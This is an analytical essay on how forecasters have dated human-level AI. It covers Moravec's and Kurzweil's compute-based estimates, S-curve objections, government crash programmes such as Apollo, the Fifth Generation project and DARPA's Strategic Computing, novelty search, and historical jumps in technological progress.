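Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Moravec knew from robotics that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Multiplying the three numbers gives a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated its computing power at 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

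Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, which played about as well as Garry Kasparov in 1997, was equivalent to a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10¹², a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that a human brain could apply a thirtieth of its power to chess. But he judged the fraction plausible only after working it out, and he might have said the same of a tenth or a hundredth.

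Moravec argued that machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, which he took to mean about $1,000 for the "brain". A $1,000 computer in 1998 carried out a few hundred million instructions a second, so computing per dollar had to rise about 300,000-fold, or by 18 doublings. If it doubled every eighteen months, as it had in the 1980s, that would take 27 years, until 2025. If it doubled every year, as Moravec thought it had begun to do, that would take until 2016. His published forecast was the 2020s.

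Kurzweil started from the brain's parts. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. By 2005 he was using 10¹⁶. His formula for how much $1,000 buys in year *y*, which he fitted to the twentieth-century machines, is

*S* = 10^(6 × 3.4^((*y* − 1900)/100) − 11).

For 2023, 3.4 to the power of 1.23 is about 4.5. Multiplying that by six and then subtracting 11 gives 16. So $1,000 should have bought the computing power of one brain in about 2023.

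Kurzweil accepts that hardware is not enough, so he in effect adds six years to 2023 for software, which gives 2029. He expected researchers to get the software by scanning brains and copying how they work. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he reasoned that brain scanners were doubling in resolution every year, databases of scans were doubling in size, and models of the brain were following close behind. AI Impacts points out that he never compares this progress with how much researchers would need to understand. The 2029 date therefore depends far more on a guess about neuroscience than on the price of chips.

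Kurzweil predicts that the Singularity, when progress becomes so fast that it breaks with all earlier history, will come in 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as expecting people to merge with AI by then and multiply their intelligence a billionfold. According to AI Impacts' reconstruction of his arithmetic, the brains of all living people together perform about 10²⁶ calculations a second. He expects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, so each year's new machines will match the computing capacity of all those brains. He places the Singularity later, in the mid-2040s, when $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations a second and each year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

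AI Impacts could see no reason why the break should come at a multiple of a billion rather than at a multiple of one, and there doesn't seem to be any. The year is also imprecise. The formula in Kurzweil's appendix reaches 10²⁶ in 2049, and in 2045 it gives a multiple of about 25 million.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who popularized the idea of the Singularity, used less arithmetic. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1983 he was more certain that it would happen than how it would happen. Ten years later he relied mainly on the steady improvement of hardware, and said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010) kept the same dates in *The Technological Singularity*.

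### If the brain estimate is wrong by a factor of 1,000

Kurzweil's own estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. He thinks a computer would need about 10¹⁶ calculations per second to copy what each region of the brain does, and about 10¹⁹ to copy the behaviour of every neuron and connection in detail. He argues that even errors of this kind shift the date by only a few years, and by his formula he is right, since $1,000 would buy 10¹⁹ calculations per second in 2031 or 2032. If 10¹⁶ were instead too high by the same factor, the date would have been 2013.

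But this depends on the growth rate. An error by a factor of *k* moves the date by log₂ *k* doubling times, so a factor of 1,000 moves it by almost exactly ten doubling times.

| Computing per dollar doubles | Delay from a 1,000-fold error | New date, if 10¹⁶ came in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ever faster, by Kurzweil's formula | 8 to 9 years | 2031–32 |
| Every year | 10 years | 2033 |
| Every 18 months | 15 years | 2038 |
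| Every two years | 20 years | 2043 |
| Every three years | 30 years | 2053 |

At the two-year doubling time that Kurzweil found for 1950 to 1966, a mistake about the brain would put the forecast off by two decades. If computing stopped improving somewhere between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹, the hardware would become affordable only if the lower figure were right.

Moravec's estimate did move. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that he put the brain at 10¹² operations a second in the 1970s, 10¹³ in the mid-1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s. His dates moved mainly because he changed his mind about who would pay:

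| When | Brain estimate | Who pays | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A project on the scale of Apollo, for a few billion dollars | About ten years away |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | An effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About twenty years away |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | The buyer of a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | The buyer of a $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

Between the last two rows he raised the estimate tenfold and cut the budget tenfold, yet the date hardly changed, because the price of computing had begun to fall faster. In the first row, the same trend implied 2030 for a personal computer and the mid-1980s for a government that wanted to get there quickly. A trend in prices gives a date only after someone has chosen a budget, and anyone who chooses $1,000 is assuming that nobody will try very hard.

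In 1998 Moravec thought it absurd to use a $20 million supercomputer as an artificial person when there were millions of real ones. Yet in the same article he noted that a large computer could do the training once, and its owner could then copy the result into any number of cheap machines. AI companies now work in roughly this way, spending far more than $20 million to train a model because millions of people will use it. Neither Moravec's figure nor Kurzweil's covers training. The $1,000 limit makes sense for the computer that runs a mind, but it has little bearing on the computer that trains one.

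Both men also assumed that software would follow hardware. Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, disagreed. He thought the computers of the early 1970s were already fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Moravec based his reply on experience. For decades AI researchers had worked on computers that ran about a million instructions a second, which was enough for a robot to follow a white line. When they got computers a hundred times as fast in the 1990s, their robots could follow roads for long distances. Programs for reading print and recognising speech also improved along with the hardware. This is decent evidence that hardware was holding the field back, but it doesn't show that hardware was the only constraint.

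### An inevitable technology that may be far off

The Mechanize founders offer GPT-4 as a recent example of an invention arriving soon after its prerequisites. Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that OpenAI trained it about two years after the necessary compute became available. If the lag is usually this short, the supply of compute largely determines when a model like this arrives, and it matters little which company builds it first.

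One example is weak evidence for this view. OpenAI had been raising money to train larger models, so we would also expect a short lag if deliberate effort drives progress. Compute was also not the only prerequisite, since researchers did not publish the type of network that GPT-4 uses until 2017. Other inventions came much longer after their prerequisites. People had cloth, paper and fire for many centuries before the Montgolfier brothers sent passengers up in a hot-air balloon in 1783.

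Even if the two-year lag is right, a forecaster still has to know how much compute human-level AI needs and how fast the supply will grow. Suppose, for illustration, that it needs a million times as much as GPT-4. Companies would reach that level in ten years if the compute they put into their largest models grew fourfold a year, but would need 29 years if it grew by 60 per cent a year.

People can therefore believe that a technology is inevitable and still expect a long wait, as two of Mechanize's founders, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, did in 2025. Both had worked at Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI. Besiroglu co-founded it in 2022, according to Fortune. In spring 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview with them titled *AGI is still 30 years away*. Taken literally, the title means about 2055, 25 years after Kurzweil's date. The blogger thezvi, who strongly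 disagreed with them, thought in *You Better Mechanize* that this belief helped explain why they were comfortable starting a company to automate all work.

There are good reasons to think that growth in the supply of compute will slow. Wiblin (2026) explains in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that AI companies have grown so fast partly by taking over chips, electricity and engineers that other industries would otherwise have used. If they continue this at the current rate, there will be little left to take by 2032. After that, they could grow only as fast as manufacturers build new chip factories and improve the chips. The next model might also cost a trillion dollars to train, and investors might refuse to pay.

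In their essay, the Mechanize founders say people can choose only whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it. This is a large concession for anyone trying to predict when a technology will arrive, because if people can hasten it, its timing is not fixed, even if it is certain to arrive.

### Where the curves level off

Forecasters were extending exponential curves long before computers existed. In the 1900s the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology as a whole. Fisher and Severini report that he expected the rate of progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

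Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with S-curves, thinks Kurzweil has made the same kind of mistake. The two have disagreed for years, even though Modis's early research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book. Modis argues that anything that grows under competition eventually reaches a limit. If so, the growth Kurzweil sees as an endless exponential could be the middle of a single large S-curve. Kurzweil replies that they agree about the shape and differ only on how long the curves will take to level off.

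Past data can hardly settle this, for a simple mathematical reason. The standard S-curve has the form

*x* = *K*/(1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the initial growth rate and *t*₀ is the moment when growth is halfway to the ceiling. Well before *t*₀ this is almost identical to an exponential curve. When *x* has reached 10 per cent of the ceiling, it is only 10 per cent below the exponential. Computers sold in the same year differ in value for money by far more than that, so nobody looking at a chart of them would notice. Yet the halfway point is then only about three doublings away, or six years for something that doubles every two years.

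Kurzweil's reply concedes that growth will level off, and his timeline depends on when. By his formula, $1,000 bought about 2.5 × 10⁹ calculations a second in 2000. Matching one brain takes 22 more doublings, and reaching the 10²⁶ of his Singularity takes 55. Modis could be right that growth will stop, and human-level AI could still arrive on time if growth stops late enough. The Singularity date is much more vulnerable because it requires another 33 doublings. Kurzweil argues that the physical limits of matter and energy will not constrain growth until after this century, but technologies often stop improving well short of what physics allows.

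Modis's own method has the opposite weakness. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and concluded that use would settle at about 72 per cent of the population. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at around 92 per cent and rising, so his ceiling was too low. Modis had said that the forecast was notional and that new data could change the curve. Still, this should have been an easy case, since a share of the population cannot exceed 100 per cent and so must have a ceiling. Smartphones probably explain some of the difference, because few people had them in 2005 and they added another way to get online. In Kurzweil's terms, a second curve had started on top of the first.

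In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers wrote many articles warning prematurely that chips could not shrink much further. Moravec recalls that the solutions already existed in research laboratories, and that companies spent enormous sums to develop them once they had to. Forecasters should therefore distrust any limit on progress derived from the limits of current methods, although a replacement for those methods may not always be available.

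AI companies now depend on a similar chain. Wiblin says they first scaled up training models to predict the next word, then training on human feedback, and then both reinforcement learning (training by rewarding correct answers) and the time models spend thinking about a question. Every method gave diminishing returns after a hundredfold or thousandfold increase, and each time the companies found something else to scale. In January 2026 Wiblin called it the "fundamental unknown" whether they would do so a fourth or fifth time. They have succeeded every time so far, which supports Kurzweil's view, but three or four successes are a short record, and nobody can identify the next method in advance.

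### Beliefs about history and technical facts

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, argue that the debate over whether AI will transform society depends more on beliefs about history than on technical knowledge. They divide the participants into "transformationalists" and "skeptics" and trace their differences to three questions: whether anything other than a living brain can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stagnate. They think science cannot prove an answer to any of the three.

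They are right about Kurzweil and Modis. Both men accept the same figures, which fit both curves, so each has to rely on a view about how technology usually behaves. Such views can also enter forecasts that look independent of them. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's argument and relied on surveys of experts. But about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run, in circles where Kurzweil's ideas were common. If those experts were extending the same trend as Kurzweil, Bostrom was unknowingly relying on the argument he had rejected.

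The argument is less useful for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Kurzweil and the founders of Mechanize agree that it is inevitable, but their dates are about 25 years apart. Their disagreement must come largely from other questions, such as which abilities AI still lacks and how much computing each will take. Those questions are technical, and nobody can answer them yet.

Forecasters also changed their minds in 2025 for technical reasons that did not require them to revise a theory of history. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over the year. According to Wiblin, people had hoped that models trained to reason about mathematics and code would also get better at everyday jobs such as booking a flight, but mostly they did not. More than two-thirds of the improvement in these models had come from giving them more time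 to reason, which companies could not afford to keep increasing at the same rate.

But new results moved the forecast by a little over two years, while Kurzweil's and Hanson's forecasts are a century or more apart. Fisher and Severini's explanation fits gaps that large, because no single year's results could close them.

They also think that believing a technology is inevitable can help make it so. Vinge argued in 1993 that superhuman machines would give such a large advantage that people would do whatever it took to build them first. Fisher and Severini write that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be mainly because enough powerful competitors have come to believe it is. In that case, the commitments of firms and governments would set the pace, even if the people making them thought they were only following technology's own path.

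## The view that progress comes from pursuing a chosen goal

Those who think that commitment drives technological progress usually point to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and to the Apollo program. No market would have paid for either result at the time, but the United States government chose both goals and funded the work until it succeeded. If AI is similar, a government or company could bring about human-level AI well ahead of commercial trends by deciding to fund it early. But in the 1980s Japan and the United States each spent heavily on machine intelligence, and neither achieved it. The effect of commitment seems to depend on how much researchers still have to discover.

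### The bomb and the Moon landing

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1942 | May 1961 |
| First success | July 1945 | July 1969 |
| Cost in the money of the time | About $2 billion | About $25 billion |
| Peak yearly spending, as a share of US GDP | 0.4% | 0.8% (all of NASA) |

Berg and Ho (2025) calculate in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* that the same shares of GDP would be about $122 billion and $244 billion a year today.

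In both cases, scientists already knew a great deal when the money arrived. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in Berlin in December 1938, and by 1940 two physicists in Britain had calculated that a few kilograms of the right kind of uranium might make a bomb. Nobody knew the best way to produce the material, so the US Army paid for several methods at once. More than 80 per cent of the money went on the plants that made uranium and plutonium, and only about 4 per cent on Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. The scientists at Los Alamos still had to invent things to a deadline. In 1944 they found that their simplest design would not work with plutonium, and developed a different one within about a year.

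When President Kennedy proposed the Moon landing, American astronauts had spent a total of 15 minutes in space. But engineers understood the physics, and a contractor was already developing the huge engine that would lift the rocket. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) conclude that a government can plan a system as complicated as the Apollo spacecraft if all the parts already exist or are within reach.

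Apollo is better evidence than the atomic bomb that commitment can determine when a goal is reached. The last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972, and nobody has walked there since, although the technology has improved greatly. If technologies arrived when their prerequisites did, we would expect someone to have gone back. The evidence from the bomb is less clear because the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, partly with the help of stolen American designs.

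Both projects are famous because they succeeded, which makes them a poor sample. Roland and Shiman suggest that DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds risky research, may fail at 85 per cent of what it attempts.

### Paying for AI before it earned money

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI. The company had no significant product to sell when Google bought it in 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million. OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015 so that it would not need to earn a return. Its backers pledged $1 billion, and OpenAI released its first commercial product in 2020.

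OpenAI began as a non-profit, but by 2019 its leaders thought they needed more money for computers than donors would give. They created a company in which investors could earn a limited profit, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI therefore combined a chosen goal with the hope of profit, and its investors were funding a goal that was still far off.

Such spending makes sense, whatever a company's current sales, if the first company to succeed gains a decisive advantage. Suppose another $100 billion would raise a company's chance of being first by three percentage points. If being first is worth $5 trillion more than being second, the spending is worth $150 billion on average. If being first is worth only $1 trillion more, the spending is worth $30 billion on average, and the company should keep its money.

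Governments can reason in the same way about power. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 proposal for how the United States might run such a project, argues that AI far beyond human ability could give whoever controls it an "unmatched strategic advantage", and that the stakes are too high to leave the leading laboratories open to Chinese spies. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project" for AGI its top recommendation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, from *Situational Awareness*, that fear of China would draw the American government deeply into AI around 2026 or 2027.

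Fisher and Severini's point about self-fulfilling beliefs applies here too. If two rivals each spend an extra $100 billion because they fear the other, the spending may not improve either one's chance of winning, but both will probably finish sooner. The original Manhattan Project began largely from fear of a German bomb, and it produced an American one even though German scientists never came close to building theirs.

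But the rivals would have confirmed only that the technology was near, not that the winner would gain a lasting advantage. The American monopoly on the bomb, for example, lasted four years. Competition also cannot produce a missing idea, as Japan and the United States found when they raced to build machine intelligence.

### The Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to overtake Western computing. The institute that ran it, ICOT, wrote in *Aim of the Project* that it planned to build computers that reason from stored knowledge. It chose logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent," and the computer works out what follows. The machines would do this on many processors at once.

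Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the project's cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and says it employed around 100 young engineers. ICOT had completed its prototype by the end of the project. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the researchers for showing that logic could guide the design of both machines and software, and that parallel processing brought enormous gains.

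The *New York Times* reported in the same month that the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer makers wanted. According to the story, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The project's technical approach had looked sensible in 1982, but by 1992 the computer industry had adopted a different one. Japan's perseverance, usually considered a strength, had kept the engineers working on the original approach.

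Both accounts can be true. The engineers built roughly the kind of machine they had planned, but it did not turn out to be a step towards machine intelligence. A project can therefore meet its technical targets without getting nearer to its goal.

### Strategic Computing

DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost just over $1 billion. Its founders used fear of the Fifth Generation to help win the money from Congress. They planned to improve chips, computers and AI software together, and to combine them in machines that could see, speak and reason. The results that Roland and Shiman describe were uneven:

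| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| A robot vehicle that could cross 50 km of country at up to 60 km/h and scout a target | DARPA cancelled it, though a related research vehicle survived |
| An electronic assistant for combat pilots | Some useful components before DARPA cancelled it |
| Software to help the navy plan battles | Two systems that the navy used |
| A general-purpose expert system for all three | Never built |
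| Speech recognition and the use of ordinary language | Met or exceeded the plan |
| Much faster parallel computers | Delivered |

The programme also produced software for planning military transport, which helped the army move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990. Some people say the software's value in the Gulf War repaid everything the programme had spent on AI. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, says a similar claim might just show how expensive wars are, or how little anyone had invested in AI.

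The expert system that DARPA wanted but did not get is the clearest example of something money could not buy. An expert system is a program made of if-then rules that engineers collect from specialists, for example about which symptoms suggest which infection. MYCIN, a medical system of the early 1970s, took twenty person-years to produce 475 rules. DARPA wanted systems with 30,000 rules. At MYCIN's rate, that would take about 1,260 person-years and, if a person-year cost $100,000, about $126 million, roughly an eighth of the budget.

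DARPA could therefore have afforded to write the rules, and it could buy the speed because computers improved as planned. But nobody knew how to make so many rules work together. In 1992 the expert-systems specialist Frederick Hayes-Roth wrote that the field still had no theory of how to enlarge such systems while keeping their behaviour intelligible. The robot vehicle had a similar problem. Its computers could process millions of points of visual data, but researchers had no reliable method for combining them into a picture of what was ahead. Roland and Shiman write that no plan could connect the parts because they had yet to be invented.

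Bad management is another possible explanation. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to organise the programme in ten years, and budget cuts disrupted it in 1986 and 1987. The reviewer in *ARPA and SCI* thinks Roland and Shiman give managers too much attention, because expert systems and robots failed for technical reasons. Parallel computing succeeded under the same agency, which supports the reviewer, but it also had steadier leadership. Stephen Squires championed it for most of the decade, while responsibility for AI passed from one manager to another. Japan provides better evidence, because its government stayed with one plan for ten years and still missed its larger goals, so steadier management would probably not have been enough.

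The promises also show how the need to raise money can shape the dates people give. Robert Kahn, who conceived Strategic Computing, wanted to fund a broad base of research and see what became possible. His superior, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would pay only for specific products, so the plan included timelines for them. Roland and Shiman judge that Kahn was more realistic. According to the review, the historians asked DARPA veterans to name one plainly truthful document from the programme, and the veterans could not think of any.

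The work on robot vehicles did eventually produce results. *ARPA and SCI* traces a line from that work through DARPA's later races for driverless vehicles to Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Those taxis drive on mapped roads, not across country, and the service opened 27 years after the programme ended. Commitment probably helped to start the field, but the original plan was no guide to when it would succeed.

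### Goals that point the wrong way

Distant goals are hard to plan for, perhaps because the steps that lead to an invention often do not resemble it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, argue that most ambitious goals "do not illuminate a path to themselves". People who fund only what looks like the goal will miss these steps. Hahn and Strassmann, for instance, split uranium while studying what happens to it when neutrons strike it. They expected to find other heavy elements and were not trying to release energy. A government that set out in 1930 to build an atomic bomb would have had little reason to pay for their experiment.

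The two computer scientists tested the idea with simulated robots in a maze. Each robot had a small neural network that controlled its movements, and it could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. A program tried out many networks, gave each a score, and made new ones by combining and randomly altering the best. In the goal-seeking version, a robot scored well if it finished close to the goal. In the novelty-seeking version, it scored well if it finished somewhere new. Its score was

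ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ),

which is the average distance between its final position *x* and the *k* nearest final positions μᵢ of other robots. The goal did not affect this score, although the program stopped when a robot happened to reach it. As a check, a further version chose networks at random.

| Maze | Goal-seeking | Novelty-seeking | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
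| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not reported |

The hard maze had dead ends that came close to the goal, while the real route first led away from it. Goal-seeking robots got stuck in the dead ends because leaving would have lowered their scores. Novelty-seeking robots gained nothing by staying where others had already been. Even in the medium maze, the goal-seeking version needed 56,000 trials on average, compared with 18,000 for the novelty-seeking version.

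This result depends on how the program measured progress, which was by straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring the walls. If it had measured the distance along the corridors, goal-seeking would probably have worked well. The experiment shows that a misleading measure can be worse than having no measure, not that goals themselves are harmful. Human researchers can also notice that they are stuck and change the measure, which the program could not do.

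The last row of the table shows a further limit to the argument. With two walls removed, robots could keep earning novelty points forever by wandering around outside. AI research looks more like this maze than the closed one, because there are endless ways for a program to be new and useless. Costs and the laws of physics rule out some of them, but probably not enough for novelty alone to be a good guide.

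Expert systems fit the dead-end story quite well. Each added rule made a program better at its job, so the field seemed to be getting closer to intelligence, but the method stopped working at a larger scale. Language models also grew out of work with other aims. In 2017, Google researchers who were mainly trying to improve machine translation published the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-4.

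OpenAI had a distant goal and still found that step useful. Its researchers tried several approaches, including programs that played video games and a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube, before they concentrated on language models. A company can pursue a fixed goal and stay flexible about how to reach it. Once a method starts to work, a committed company can put far more money into it than its current uses would justify. The history of AI suggests that many of the necessary steps came from curiosity and commerce, and that commitment mattered most in following them up.

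### Whether general AI is a useful goal

Some researchers think the field should drop AGI as a goal. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that talk of AGI worsens six common problems in setting research goals. For example, people who use the term may think they agree when they mean different things, and a goal can become popular through luck or financial incentives instead of merit. They would replace AGI with many specific scientific, engineering and social goals. If the field needs a single goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings.

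The best reply is that a broad goal can justify research into general methods before anyone knows what they are for. Cooper's specific products gave Strategic Computing clear targets, but they did not help anyone find the missing methods. OpenAI could fund early language models without first showing that they would make a good translation service or search engine, because the company was looking for something general. A shared ambition also attracts talented people and investors, as the Moon landing did.

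This reply works better as a defence of broad research than of AGI in particular. Kahn wanted the same freedom for Strategic Computing, and he could have had it without promising a thinking machine. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also identify a real problem for forecasters. A company can spend billions of dollars on AGI without settling what would count as success, whereas in July 1969 anyone could tell whether astronauts had landed on the Moon.

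### What commitment does to the date

A forecaster who holds this view has to estimate how hard people will try and whether they already know the remaining steps. An example shows why the second estimate matters so much. Suppose known engineering work will take ten years at present funding, or five with a crash programme. Suppose there is also a 50 per cent chance that the field first needs a new idea, which could come at any time but would take twenty years on average.

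Nobody can finish within seven years without the programme. If no new idea is needed, the programme is certain to succeed in that time. If one is needed, it has to appear within the first two years, which has about a 10 per cent chance of happening. The programme therefore raises the overall chance of success from zero to about 55 per cent, and about 50 of those points come from the possibility that no new idea is needed. Even if the programme also halved the average wait for the idea, the total would rise only to about 59 per cent.

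People can agree about a government's commitment and still disagree about when AI will reach human level. Someone who thinks AI is where nuclear physics was in 1942 should expect a large programme to bring that date much closer, while someone who thinks it is where expert systems were in 1983 should expect the same programme to produce faster computers and useful by-products.

Compute is the part of the problem that money can most obviously buy. Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, estimated that a US national project could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027 if the government pooled private AI chips and spent the same share of GDP as Apollo did at its peak. That run would use 10,000 times as many calculations as GPT-4 needed and would come about two years ahead of the existing trend.

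They reached this figure in two ways. They first assumed spending of $244 billion a year for three years, on chips that improve by 30 per cent a year and run at 40 per cent of their full speed for 100 days, and got 1.2 × 10²⁹. They then extended the trend in Nvidia's sales, assumed that the government would gather most of the American chips, and got about 3 × 10²⁹. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired power in 2027.

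Berg and Ho expected private companies to buy almost as many chips as the project would, at around $230 billion a year, so much of the gain would come from putting the chips under one organisation. They estimated that this alone would give the largest training project four or five times as much compute, which is about a year's growth when compute grows fourfold annually, but a government can pool the chips only once. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If the leading companies' share keeps growing, a government will have less to add by taking over the rest.

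The estimate also leaves out several likely delays. Berg and Ho assumed ample money and political support, and they acknowledged that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. Researchers need time to run smaller experiments before they risk an enormous training run, and more chips would not eliminate that wait. The spending calculation covers three years, so a project that followed it from late 2026 could not finish by the end of 2027.

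Two years of extra growth in compute would bring human-level AI two years closer only if compute were the main thing missing. A forecaster who believes it is, and who expects human-level AI in 2030, could reasonably move the date to about 2028 if a government began a project to provide that compute in time. A forecaster who thinks researchers still lack an idea as basic as nuclear fission should move the date much less.

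## Whether advances come in small steps or large ones

A forecaster who thinks AI still lacks a basic idea has to judge how much that idea would add. If progress usually comes in small steps, even a good idea moves the field forward by a few months, and the trend of recent years is a reasonable guide to the next few. If a few large steps account for most progress, human-level AI could arrive much earlier than the trend implies, and several years of smooth progress are weak evidence that the next step will be small. Large jumps have occurred in the history of technology, but they are uncommon. In AI, a few large ideas seem to have produced most of the gains in efficiency, although much of the benefit arrived gradually.

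### Jumps in the history of technology

Much of the historical evidence comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers expanded until 2020. They started from about ninety suggestions. Some came from questions on Facebook and Quora, some from people hoping to win a bounty, and some from searching Google Images for abrupt graphs (AI Impacts, 2019). The researchers studied 38 trends in about 21 areas, including building heights and the speed of transatlantic messages.

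AI Impacts measured each jump in years, by calculating how long the new progress would have taken at the previous rate and subtracting the time that had actually passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year. If a new machine takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is worth 95 years. A jump had to be worth at least ten years to count and at least a hundred to count as large. Sparse or noisy data can also put a new point far from the trend line, so a researcher judged whether each jump clearly broke an established trend, and AI Impacts calls the ones that did "robust".

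The 38 trends contained 39 jumps of more than a century, but only 14 of them were robust. Ten events caused all 14:

| Event | Year | What jumped | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, a steamship | 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
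| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German cannon | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per kilogram of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 |
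| YBCO, a ceramic | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large, robust jump. This share is far too high to apply to technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they expected to jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey of 50 technologies, found 12 with big jumps. It assumes that a closer look would confirm a third of them, which gives 4 in 50, or 8 per cent, and says even this may be too high.

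Even in AI Impacts' sample, large robust jumps accounted for only 14 per cent of all progress on average, which fits Robin Hanson's view that most progress comes in small steps. But the share was 38 per cent in the trends that had such a jump, and forecasters do not know beforehand whether AI will be one of them.

These figures do not give a usable probability for AI either. AI Impacts found about 0.001 large robust jumps per trend per year, which would make the chance of one in the next 15 years about 1.5 per cent. It also found that 1.4 per cent of new data points were such jumps, which would make the chance about 25 per cent if AI sets twenty new records over the same period. The two estimates differ so much because many of the trends cover centuries in which little happened, whereas AI companies set new records every few months.

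Several of the jumps occurred in measures that few people were trying to improve. Katja Grace, who led the project, recounts in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and it lost money for years. The Paris Gun, used mainly to frighten Parisians, fired shells 25 miles up, when the previous record she knew of was about one mile. Engineers could perhaps have built such a gun earlier if anyone had wanted one. Trends in product features, such as ship size, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, counting the smaller and less certain ones, while the other trends averaged 0.7.

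Some large jumps happened when steady progress crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then, they were about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Someone who had plotted the range of aeroplanes could have predicted this jump, so large jumps are not always a surprise.

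The two AI trends in the study were smooth. Between 1984 and 2018, the best chess programs never jumped ahead by ten years' worth of progress at once, and the most striking point, in 2008, was four years ahead of the trend. Even AlexNet, which persuaded much of the field to switch to neural networks, was only a few years ahead of earlier results in the ImageNet contest, though those results covered just two years. An idea can therefore transform a field without causing what AI Impacts would call a discontinuity.

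A change in the speed of progress may matter more for timelines than a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The temperature record for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before YBCO and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a forecaster who sees AI jump should expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old rate.

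### How the choice of measure makes a jump

Nuclear weapons are the largest jump in the table, but only when measured by explosive power per kilogram. Over about a thousand years, chemists raised this from roughly half that of TNT to twice that of TNT, which is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That added another 11 doublings, or about 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts used more exact figures and got about 7,000 years.

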